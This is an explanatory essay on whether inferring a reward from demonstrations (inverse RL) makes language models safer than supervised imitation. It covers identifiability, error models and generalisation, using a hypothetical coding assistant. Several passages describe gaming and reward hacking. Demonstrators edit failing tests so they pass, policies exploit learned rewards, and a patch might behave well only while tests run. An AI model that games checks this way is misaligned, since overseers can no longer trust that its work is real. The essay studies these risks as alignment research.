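# Whether inferring a reward from demonstrations makes language models safer than imitating them

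## Copying behaviour and inferring its purpose

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a huge body of documents, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. For this further training, they often collect demonstrations, or example responses showing the behaviour they want. The source of these responses, called the demonstrator, may be a person or a stronger model.

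Developers can use demonstrations in two ways. In plain imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they adjust the model until it gives the demonstrated responses high probability. In reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), they first look for a scoring function that gives the demonstrated behaviour a high score, and then train the model to score well on it. This is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it.

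In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on these methods, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained on a reward inferred from demonstrations can make sensible decisions in situations the demonstrations never covered, and can depart from the examples in ways that still fit the demonstrator's intent. If so, reward inference should be safer than imitation, but whether they are right depends on details of how the two methods work.

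In a made-up example, a company wants a coding assistant that fixes bugs. Its demonstrations are thousands of patches written by its engineers, each paired with the bug report and the faulty code. All the patches pass the company's automated tests. Most repair the fault, but in about 5% of them, an engineer in a hurry edited the failing test until it passed. The data doesn't show which patches those are.

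### Writing as a sequence of choices

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it takes the prompt and any text already following it, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token, appends it and runs the model again. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns the text so far into these probabilities.

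*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) describes text generation in the standard vocabulary of sequential decisions. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with the token added. If the text reads "The color of the sky is" and the model picks "blue", the next state is certain to be "The color of the sky is blue". The next state is less certain for a robot learning from demonstrations, since its wheels may slip. It is therefore easy to find out where a language model's choices lead. However, the process lacks a reward, because nothing in the text marks the finished answer as good or bad.

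The probability of a whole response y = (y₁, …, yₘ) to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

### The imitation loss

SFT takes the logarithm of that product, flips the sign and averages over the demonstrations:

L(π) = − average over demonstrations (x, y) of [ log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁) ]

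The loss depends on how much probability the model gave to each token the engineer typed in a patch, given what the engineer had typed before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the total loss.

Minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator's distribution to the model's, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. The divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for something the demonstrator does approaches zero. To keep it low, the model must give some probability to everything in the data, including the bad patches in the coding assistant's training data. If nothing in the prompts distinguishes the hurried cases from the rest, the model that minimizes the loss edits the tests about 5 times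 in 100.

SFT is also off-policy, meaning that the model trains on responses from another source. On-policy training uses responses the model itself has just produced. In use, the assistant continues its own half-written patch instead of an engineer's. If it makes a mistake in the third line, it has to continue a kind of text that no engineer wrote, which SFT gave it no practice in doing. Errors can then build up, and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the known weaknesses of imitation.

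### The reward-inference loop

Reward inference for language models usually runs as a loop, often starting from a model that has already gone through SFT. In the version Zeng and colleagues give, the steps are:

1. Give the current model the prompts from the demonstration set and collect its own responses.
2. Fit a reward r(x, y), a function that returns one number for a prompt and a response, so that each demonstration y scores above the model's response y′. A common loss is −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
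3. Train the policy to raise its average reward, minus a charge for moving away from a fixed reference model π₀: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).
4. Go back to the first step, because the model's responses have changed and the reward needs fitting against the new ones.

The third step uses a KL penalty to discourage the policy from diverging from a reference π₀, typically the SFT model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the policy very close to π₀, while a small β lets it change much more to increase the reward. Those changes may include reward hacking, in which the policy scores high but fails at what the reward was meant to measure.

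Most of this resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare two responses and the reward is trained on their judgments. The loop above uses no human judgments and always ranks the demonstration above the model's response. Zeng and colleagues call that reasonable, assuming the demonstrations are high quality. For the coding assistant, that assumption is false 5 times in 100. In those cases, the second step trains the reward to rank an edited test above whatever the model wrote, even an honest repair.

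The simplest form of the policy update is an algorithm called REINFORCE. The developer samples a response from the model, computes the parameter change that would make that response more likely, and multiplies the change by the reward. SFT makes the same sort of change, but for the demonstrator's responses, and gives each a weight of one.

### The maximum-entropy form

The optimization in the third step has an exact solution:

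πᵣ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model gives every response the same probability, the probability of a response is proportional to exp(r/β), or to exp(r) when β is 1. This is the maximum-entropy form from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, which dealt with imitating sequences of decisions well before anyone applied the idea to language models. This form assumes that the demonstrator usually, but not always, picks the better option. If two patches are equally likely under π₀ and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring patch is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1.

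To infer a reward in this form, the developer looks for the r that makes the demonstrations most probable under πᵣ. (More than one r will do.) The direction in which to change r is

(1/β) × [ ∇r(x, y) − average of ∇r(x, y′) over responses y′ drawn from πᵣ ]

Fitting the reward raises it on the demonstration and lowers it on what the current best policy produces. The first two steps of the loop come from this. Computing Z(x) exactly would require summing over every possible response, so the method approximates the sum by sampling from the model.

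SFT and maximum-entropy inference both maximize the probability of the demonstrations, but maximum-entropy inference also requires the policy to be the best one for some reward. Practically any policy meets this requirement, because the formula can be rearranged to give a reward for which that policy is best, r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). If the reward model could represent any function and training ran to the end, maximum-entropy inference would therefore arrive at the same policy as SFT. Any advantage over SFT has to come from limits on the reward model or from the path that training takes.

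*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a related puzzle about training in general. Passing data through a reward model can only lose information, and sampling from the model being trained creates none, yet the strongest fine-tuning results come from doing both.

### The discriminator form

A second version replaces the pairwise fit with a classifier. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced it outside language, by analogy with image generators that train against a detector of fakes. The discriminator D(x, y) estimates the probability that a response is a demonstration and not the model's own. The developer fits it by maximizing

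average of log D(x, y) over demonstrations + average of log(1 − D(x, y′)) over the model's responses

and then trains the policy, again with a KL penalty, on the reward log D(x, y). That is the reward Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use for chat models. Ho and Ermon's original was −log(1 − D), which in the ideal case leads to the same place.

An ideal discriminator returns D = p/(p + π), where p is the demonstrator's probability for the response and π is the model's. Suppose the discriminator can distinguish only test edits from honest repairs, and the assistant currently edits tests 1 time in 100, while the engineers did so 5 times in 100. For a test edit, D is 5/(5 + 1), or 0.83, and the reward is −0.18. For an honest repair, D is 95/(95 + 99), or 0.49, and the reward is −0.71. Test edits get the higher reward until the assistant makes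 them as often as the engineers did. At that point D is 0.5 for both kinds of patch, so their rewards are equal.

A reward that becomes constant once the model succeeds is an odd kind of purpose, because it describes the remaining gap between the model's texts and the demonstrations and changes whenever the model does. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish imitation, which recovers the demonstrator's behaviour directly, from inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward whose maximization would produce that behaviour. By that distinction, Ho and Ermon's method is closer to imitation, and they presented it as a way to get the policy without the slow step of recovering a reward first. The language-model literature mostly calls both approaches inverse reinforcement learning.

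The real experiment closest to the coding assistant example uses the discriminator form. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways on 22,000 buggy programs from coding competitions, each with a human-written fix. SFT produced small edits like those people make, but did not reliably fix the bugs. Reinforcement learning on the unit tests alone fixed more bugs, mostly by rewriting the program from scratch, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. Using only the discriminator's score as the reward produced small edits but did not improve accuracy. Multiplying that score by whether the program passed the tests raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small.

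Damani and colleagues infer that the style of a fix is easier to learn from demonstrations than its correctness, because the style is visible in the text. This is a concern for anyone who hopes to infer the purpose behind demonstrations. Their programs also had an advantage over the company's patches, because the model could not change the tests.

### Three changes at once

A developer who moves from SFT to the full loop usually changes three things at once: training uses an explicit reward, the model learns from its own outputs, and training pushes it to maximize a score rather than to imitate examples.

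Published comparisons often vary the use of a learned reward, training on the model's own text, and the amount of training all at once. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Two rounds of learning a reward and training the model with it raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 5.37 to 6.60. The researchers see this as support for learning a reward, but the improved model had also trained on its own text and received more training overall.

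A method can make some of the three changes without the others. Wulfmeier and colleagues derive an offline method that uses only the demonstrations. It adds a term to the SFT loss that ties the model's token probabilities to an estimate of future reward, and when that term's coefficient is zero, the method is ordinary SFT. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which the tutorial also covers, trains on pairs made of a demonstration and the model's own response, with no separate reward model. Wiliński and colleagues tried using their inferred reward to pick the best of 16 candidate responses, without changing the model's weights.

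| Method | Separate reward | Trains on the model's own outputs | Pushes to maximize a score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | no | no | no |
| Offline inverse RL | no, though one can be computed from the model | no | only implicitly |
| SPIN | no | yes | only implicitly |
| Best of 16 by inferred reward | yes | no | yes, when the model is used |
| Full loop | yes | yes | yes |

Inferring a reward from demonstrations and training a model to maximize it could affect safety in several ways. An explicit reward gives people something to inspect. Practice on its own outputs may help the model recover from its own mistakes. Maximizing the reward could help the model outperform its demonstrators, but it also makes reward hacking possible.

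### What would count as safer

Most experiments in this field measure quality, using accuracy, benchmark scores, or how often a judge prefers one response to another. A model can score better on any of these and still be less safe. For a model trained on demonstrations, "safer" can mean at least five things, each of which can be tested with the coding assistant.

- Its behaviour stays acceptable in unfamiliar situations. Faced with a project that has no tests at all, the assistant still tries to repair the fault.
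- It leaves out the demonstrators' errors. The assistant does not edit tests to make them pass, even though some engineers did.
- It does not exploit the training signal. The assistant does not find some new trick, absent from every patch in the data, that the reward happens to score highly.
- It keeps its earlier safety training. If the model refused to write malware before it saw the patches, it refuses afterwards.
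- People can check the objective it was trained on. An engineer can find out whether that objective favours test edits before the assistant ships.

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. SFT has an advantage on the third because it offers no score to exploit, but it has a disadvantage on the second because its loss penalizes the model for every demonstrated error it fails to reproduce.

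## What demonstrations reveal about a reward

Reward inference assumes that what people do shows what they want. Researchers were examining that assumption long before anyone applied it to language models, and most of their results are negative. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the basic difficulty, which they called degeneracy, as the existence of a large set of rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal. The extreme case is a constant reward. If every patch the coding assistant could write scores 5, then every patch is optimal, including all the engineers' patches. This reward fits the data perfectly but gives no reason to prefer one patch to another.

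Ng and Russell suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit, the one that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This is a heuristic, since the demonstrator's actual reward may not be the one with the sharpest separation.

### What noisy choices reveal

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a demonstrator who always takes the best option reveals which option is best, but not how much worse the others are. Noisy demonstrators reveal more. If engineers make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, the frequencies of their choices show how much better one option is than another. This is the maximum-entropy assumption of Ziebart and colleagues, under which it is known exactly what an observer can recover.

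Economists got there first. Magnac and Thesmar published the result in 2002 for people making repeated choices among a few alternatives, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a version for reinforcement learning. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that the two fields were using the same model under different names. For a state s, an action a and a next state s′, the rewards that produce a policy π are exactly those of the form

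r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × average of v(s′)

Here β is the demonstrator's noise level, γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one, and v is any function of the state. Each choice of v gives a different reward, but all these rewards lead to the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues also explain this by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) numbers, which leaves one free number per state.

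Rewards in this family differ by potential shaping, which adds an amount to the reward in one state and subtracts it in the next, so the changes cancel along any path, apart from an amount that depends on the starting point. A reward is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions narrow it down to one answer or to a set of equivalent ones. Here they narrow it down to a set of rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

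For a language model the formula gets simpler. If the whole response counts as one choice, the episode ends with it and there is no next state to value. With a reference model that favours no response over another, what remains is

r(x, y) = β log π(y | x) + c(x)

where c(x) is an unknown constant for each prompt. Cao and colleagues assume that β is known, but nobody has measured how careful the company's engineers were, so the scale of the reward is unknown too. If the developer scores single tokens instead, two rewards can disagree completely about which token in a patch earned the credit and still give the whole patch the same total, up to that constant. More demonstrations do not remove the constant. Cao and colleagues show that a starting state to which the process never returns keeps a free constant of its own, and a text that only grows never returns to its prompt.

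An inferred reward can rank the patches for one bug report, but its scores can't be compared across bug reports. A developer who wants to ship only patches scoring above 2 has no basis for that threshold, because 2 may be the best score for one bug and the worst for another. The reward's scale is also unknown, so a developer who adds it to something else, such as points for passing the tests, doesn't know how much weight to give each.

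### Five explanations of the same choices

Suppose that for one kind of bug, the engineers repair the faulty function 70% of the time, add a special case that hides the fault 20% of the time, and edit the failing test 10% of the time. If they are noisily rational with β = 1, the reward for each option is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant. The logarithms are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. A constant of 2.30 sets the reward for editing the test to zero and gives rewards of 1.95, 0.69 and 0.

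Other demonstrators would produce the same percentages:

| Assumed demonstrator | Repair | Hide the fault | Edit the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisily rational, β = 1 | 1.95 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Noisily rational, β = 2 | 3.89 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Seeks the worst option, β = 1 | −1.95 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Chooses regardless of reward | anything | anything | anything |
| Runs out of time in 9% of cases and edits the test; otherwise noisily rational, β = 1 | 4.25 | 3.00 | 0 |

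At β = 2 the engineers are noisier, so the reward gaps must be twice as large to produce the same frequencies. For someone who seeks the worst outcome, every gap changes sign. In the last row, 9 of the 10 test edits in every 100 patches come from the clock, which leaves deliberate choices in the ratio 70 to 20 to 1. The natural logarithms of 70 and 20 are 4.25 and 3.00.

All five rows fit the demonstrations exactly, so a million more patches for the same kind of bug would not distinguish between them. But a developer who believes the third row should train the assistant to edit tests, whereas repair is best in the first and last rows. In the first row, hiding the fault is closer in value to a test edit than to a repair, while in the last it is much closer to a repair.

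### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

The patches alone don't rule out that the engineers were trying to write the worst patches they could, implausible as that is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes a person as a pair: a reward R, and a planner p that turns a reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and haste. An observer sees only the result, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner that always produces the observed behaviour, whatever the reward, is enough (the fourth row of the table).

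The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the thing in question, and describe three absurd explanations that do very well on it:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the highest-scoring action, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for everything else;
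- a planner that always takes the lowest-scoring action, with the negative of that reward.

Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour in any pair that fits it, so no pair can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Each of the three absurd pairs is that description plus a few lines of code, which puts it close to the minimum length. Every pair, including the true one, also has a twin in which the reward is negated and the planner negates whatever reward it receives. The twin is longer by about two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

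The true pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record which actions were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A true account of those people would have to include the size of the effect and the reason it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. That the true pair is longer is a conjecture, which they support with argument. They also concede that program length depends on the programming language, and that the true pair could be the shortest in a contrived one. But in any language that can express a minus sign briefly, the true pair's negated twin is still about as short as the true pair.

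Something close to the second absurd pair can arise in language-model training, when an unrestricted maximum-entropy fit returns a reward that only restates the demonstrator's policy as a score. Every habit in the data then counts as something the demonstrator wanted, and more frequent habits count as more wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires what they call normative assumptions, which are about what people want or how they err and can't be learned from observation alone. One such assumption is that engineers do not value edited tests for their own sake. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them. The training loop that Zeng and colleagues describe also contains one, since it always ranks the demonstration above the model's own response.

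### When the error model is wrong

Every method that returns a reward has an error model, which is an assumption about how behaviour departs from what the demonstrator wants. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, show how a slightly wrong error model can lead to a badly wrong reward. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and, like many people, leaves it to the last day. They ran reward inference on her choices with two error models. The first assumed that Alice chose optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that she did not care about the paper. When she finished on the ninth day, it treated the whole sequence as noise, and the probability returned roughly to its starting value. The second model allowed for Alice giving too much weight to immediate costs, and it never gave a high probability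 that she didn't care.

More accurate prediction does not reliably fix this. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors about the route may do worse.

The coding assistant's data has the same problem. A reward for passing the tests explains every patch, including those that edit the tests. The company wants a reward for repairing the fault, but to infer that reward, the learner must treat 5% of the patches as lapses. If it assumes few lapses, it will choose the reward for passing the tests. The learner can also go wrong by misjudging what the demonstrator knew. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes the person knew it was closed, it concludes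 that they wanted a walk. Likewise, an engineer may have edited a test because a colleague had mentioned that it was wrong, and the learner may not know this.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyzes how much of this the standard error models can tolerate. It calls a model robust to a mistake if the inferred reward still leads to the right conclusions, for instance about which policies are optimal. The assumption that people choose optimally is not robust to any mistake. Noisy rationality is much more robust, and their *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that assuming the wrong noise level doesn't change the ranking of policies, which matches the first two rows of the table. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adds that noisy rationality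 finds the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes the best action most often.

That condition is useful because a developer can think about whether it holds. For most of the company's bugs, the most common patch is an honest repair, so the inferred reward ranks the right patch first. But for bugs so hard that most engineers gave up and edited the test, it ranks the test edit first. Even when the reward ranks the right patch first, its scores for the other patches can be wrong, and a policy trained with a KL penalty still gives those patches some probability.

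Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models is robust to a mistake about how actions lead to new states, or about how much the demonstrator discounts the future. Within the text, neither mistake seems to arise, because the result of appending a token is certain and a whole response needs no discounting. But an engineer's choice also had consequences outside the text, such as a missed release or a colleague having to deal with the code later, and a learner trained only on text has no model of those.

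Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, derive exact conditions for how far behaviour may depart from the assumed model before the error in the reward passes a given threshold. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Hong and others showed in 2023 that arbitrarily small errors in the behaviour model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward when actions are continuous. Language models' responses are discrete, so that result does not transfer directly to them.

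### When the ambiguity is harmless

Much of this ambiguity is harmless in the setting the data came from, because the trained policy still reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. The constant c(x) cancels both in a loss that compares two responses to the same prompt and in the formula for the best policy. The unknown scale does not matter if the developer trains the policy at the noise level used to infer the reward. Even the sign-flipped reward works if the developer then trains the policy to minimise it.

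SFT already aims at that behaviour, so this defence covers only the cases where the reward adds nothing. To get the promised gains, the developer must use the reward differently, such as by optimizing it harder than the demonstrators did. Halving the noise level, for example, changes 70, 20 and 10% to about 91, 7 and 2%. This makes the assistant better than the engineers if they were noisily rational, but moves it further from what they wanted if the third row of the table is true. This is why the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that doing better than people requires a model of their mistakes.

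*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a reward carries over to new dynamics and new constraints only if the data identify it up to a constant. Shaping terms that cancelled under the old dynamics may not cancel under the new ones.

### Narrowing the set of rewards

Watching the same people under different conditions can reveal more about their reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount rates, are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, provided the demonstrators are noisily rational and want the same thing in both. The company could compare patches from quiet weeks with patches from the hours before a release. If the test edits cluster before releases, haste explains them better than preference does. This does not solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann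 raise, because the reward with its sign flipped, paired with a demonstrator who minimises it, fits the behaviour in every environment. But it helps anyone who has already ruled out such pairs.

Economists often add an assumption instead. Magnac and Thesmar's identification result fixes the reward of one action in every state in advance. In a classic study of bus maintenance that Kang describes, that action is replacing the engine, because the cost of a new engine is part of the model. A developer could give refusal a reward of zero for every prompt, which would remove the free constants. But the scores would be comparable across prompts only if all refusals were equally good, and refusing to write malware is better than refusing to fix an ordinary bug.

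Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a variant of the discriminator method, is meant to separate reward from potential. Kang finds that it succeeds only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. Text generation has deterministic dynamics, but real training runs do not reach exact equilibria. Without the other conditions, the discriminator's equilibrium gives the logarithm of the demonstrator's probabilities, which was already available.

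Language can supply information that behaviour lacks. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to hand over a coffee mug. A demonstration alone might mean "stay near the person", "avoid the laptop" or both. For each instruction, a language model marked which of the 19 components of the robot's state mattered, and training penalized the reward model when its output depended on the others. When an instruction was vague, such as "Stay away", a language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and proposed what the person meant to avoid. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier language-based methods, with up to 4.7 times less data.

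The experiment shows that words can clarify what a demonstration was about. Because Hwang and colleagues assume noisy rationality, it does not show whether words can also clarify how the demonstrator errs. In simulation, they also chose the true preferences from 242 combinations of five features, so the reward model could always express them. The company could similarly attach the instruction "repair the fault and leave the tests alone" to its patches. That would rule out the reward for merely passing the tests, but the instruction would then supply information that the method was meant to infer from the demonstrations.

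Schwarzer and colleagues replace the error model with labelled examples. They collect behaviour on tasks where the reward is known and train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour. With enough data, the method makes the best predictions the behaviour allows, even if the demonstrators are clumsy or only gesturing. It came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour and worked on simulated robot tasks. But people must behave the same way in the labelled tasks and in deployment. The company could have reviewers record, for a few hundred patches, whether the fault was really gone, and learn from those records what a hurried patch looks like. The normative assumption would then be in the reviewers' judgments, which is better than having it in a formula because people can argue about the judgments one by one. However, engineers who know that a reviewer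 will check their patches may stop taking the shortcuts the network needs to learn about.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

A developer who cannot further narrow the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations can try to find a policy that does well whichever one is true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the set. They also compute that loss, so the developer can see when the data are too uninformative for the task.

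The table shows how much this depends on what is in the set. If each reward is rescaled so that the best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0, the two noisily rational rows have the same reward. If the set contains only those rows, repairing the fault has a loss of zero. If it also contains the demonstrator who seeks the worst, repair has a loss of 0 under one reward and 1 under the other, and a test edit does the reverse. Whatever mixture of patches the assistant writes, its losses under the two rewards add up to 1, so the lowest loss it can guarantee is 0.5, which it achieves by tossing a coin between repairing the fault and editing the test. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a similar general result that without assumptions about the planner, any policy risks at least half of the largest possible loss.

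So the worst-case method helps once someone has excluded the perverse explanations, but it can't exclude them itself. In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, ambiguity about the reward matters only when the developer is planning for something new. If the aim is to match the demonstrator's results, copying the demonstrator has a loss of zero under every reward in the set. Considering the whole set, instead of committing to one reward, can also give a system a reason to defer to people.

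### Responses nobody gave

All of this concerns options that demonstrators sometimes choose. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability result to continuous states and actions, where the reward is also undetermined for anything the expert never does, because it can take other values there without changing the expert's optimal behaviour. For a language model, that includes most possible responses to a prompt, since any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them. The scores for the rest depend on how the reward model happens to generalize.

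If we assume the engineers are noisily rational, an action's absence from their demonstrations is still some evidence that its reward is low. Suppose none of 1,000 patches detects when the tests are running and behaves well only then. The engineers' rate of writing such patches is then probably below 0.3%. At β = 1, that puts the reward of such a patch at least 5.5 points below that of a repair they choose 70% of the time. But this inference assumes that the engineers considered the trick and rejected it. Steinhardt and Evans warn that a learner that wrongly believes someone could have taken an action may conclude that the person strongly values not taking it. An excellent repair that no engineer thought of would also be missing from the data, and the same argument would give it the same low score.

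Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in conditions nobody has observed. They have AI agents in mind, but the mathematics applies to any agent that maximizes expected utility according to an internal model of the world, such as an idealized engineer. Their observer also sees the utility the agent obtains, which is not available in reward inference.

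In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned the exact effects of both. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Two models of the world agree on everything observed so far but predict different results for these patients. The first treatment succeeds in 20% of them and the second in 80% under one model, while the rates are 80% and 40% under the other. The AI's past behaviour fits both models, so an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

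The limits depend on how much the observer knows about the change. If the change sets a known variable to a known value, the observer can sometimes rule out a choice, and this is easier if that value was common in the old data. Watching the agent in several environments tightens the bounds further. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, the observer can't rule out any choice, however much past behaviour it has seen. These are worst-case results over every model of the world that fits, so a choice the observer can't rule out may still be very unlikely.

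The bounds loosen when the agent pursues something other than the measured utility. In the medical example, the difference in expected utility between the two treatments lies between −1 and 1. An observer who sees the true utility knows that the agent's estimate of one treatment's advantage is at least −0.4, and of the other's at least −0.8. If the agent has its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the measured standard are also healthy by the agent's, the bounds drop to −0.64 and −0.82. With no known connection between the two standards, both bounds drop to −1, and the observer learns nothing about the choice from past behaviour. A developer who has only demonstrations knows of no such connection until an error model provides one.

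## Whether an inferred reward carries over to new situations

The coding assistant has no demonstrations to follow when a project lacks automated tests. If it learned only to reproduce patches, it may write code that looks like a patch but doesn't repair the fault. It should still try to repair the fault if it learned what the patches were for.

This argument for reward inference assumes that the reward describes the task more simply than the policy does, that the developer can learn the reward from the available demonstrations, and that optimizing it in a new situation produces the behaviour the demonstrators would have wanted there.

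### Simple rewards and complicated policies

One sentence can define winning at chess, but advice on how to play well fills many books. Ng and Russell thought this was typical, and described the reward as the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. For the coding assistant, "the fault is gone and nothing else has broken" is much shorter than a set of rules for repairing every kind of fault. A simpler rule takes less data to learn and is less likely to contain exceptions that happen to fit the training examples but fail elsewhere.

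Swamy and colleagues asked why the strongest fine-tuning methods use a reward model. Of the several explanations they tested, they found the most support for one that applies when checking an answer is easier than producing it. In that case, the reward model can learn well from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best for some simple checker, a much smaller set than all policies. However, their reward models learned from people's choices between two responses. A demonstration gives less guidance because it comes with no worse response to compare it with.

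Whether checking is easier also depends on the checker. Running a patched program takes less skill than writing the patch, but a reward model that only reads the patch has to predict what the code will do, which may be nearly as hard as fixing the bug. The rule "refuse if the answer would help someone cause serious harm" is short, but applying it takes a lot of knowledge about what causes harm and how people disguise harmful requests.

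The learned reward need not be simple. Developers often build the reward model from the same language model as the policy, so it can represent rules as complicated as the policy's, including one that scores a response by how typical it is of the demonstrators.

### Accidental features

A model that imitates demonstrations can learn to rely on the wrong cues. For example, if a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, a model trained on video that shows the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. If that model then drives the car, it may fail to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on something that accompanied the demonstrator's choice but did not cause it. Because the model's predictions fit the training data, the mistake shows only when the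 situation changes.

Learned rewards have the same weakness, usually called reward misidentification. The usual loss trains the reward model to score demonstrations above the policy's responses, which it can do using any feature that separates the two. If the engineers end every patch with a ticket number and the assistant does not, the reward model can get a perfect score by checking for ticket numbers. In a 2024 paper on learning from demonstrations, Sun and van der Schaar warn that naive reward modelling of this kind can fail because the policy exploits the reward, and they propose a reward model designed to avoid this. In Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment, the discriminator similarly learned the style of human fixes more readily than their correctness.

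Refitting the reward in each round, which SFT does not do, helps with some of these shortcuts. Once the assistant starts adding ticket numbers, they no longer separate its patches from the engineers', and refitting has to rely on another difference. But refitting exposes a shortcut only if the policy produces responses that have the accidental feature and lack the good one. If the reward model favours patches that mention a test file, and all the training projects have tests, the problem will not show up in the data or the assistant's outputs until the assistant works on the project without tests.

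Even a reward model free of such shortcuts would face the ambiguity that demonstrations leave about the reward.

### Using the reward in the new situation

In robotics, a planner can use a learned reward to search for a high-scoring route through a new course. With chat models, the developer usually uses the reward only during training, on a fixed collection of prompts, and then releases the policy without it. When a user brings a project with no tests, the assistant therefore relies on the habits it learned on other projects, as an SFT model would.

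A developer can respond to this by training the policy on extra prompts that have no demonstrations. The company could collect bug reports from projects without tests and have the reward model score the assistant's patches, without paying engineers to fix the bugs. This is an advantage of having a reward, because SFT can't learn from a prompt without a response. The developer can also keep the reward model running after release and use it to choose among several candidate responses, as Wiliński and colleagues did.

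Both approaches assume that the reward model scores unfamiliar patches more reliably than an SFT model writes them. But the reward model is also a neural network trained on limited examples, so it may be just as unreliable on them. The only general reason to expect it to do better is that a reward is simpler to learn than the behavior, and it is uncertain whether this holds for the tasks where safety matters most.

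### Errors that build up

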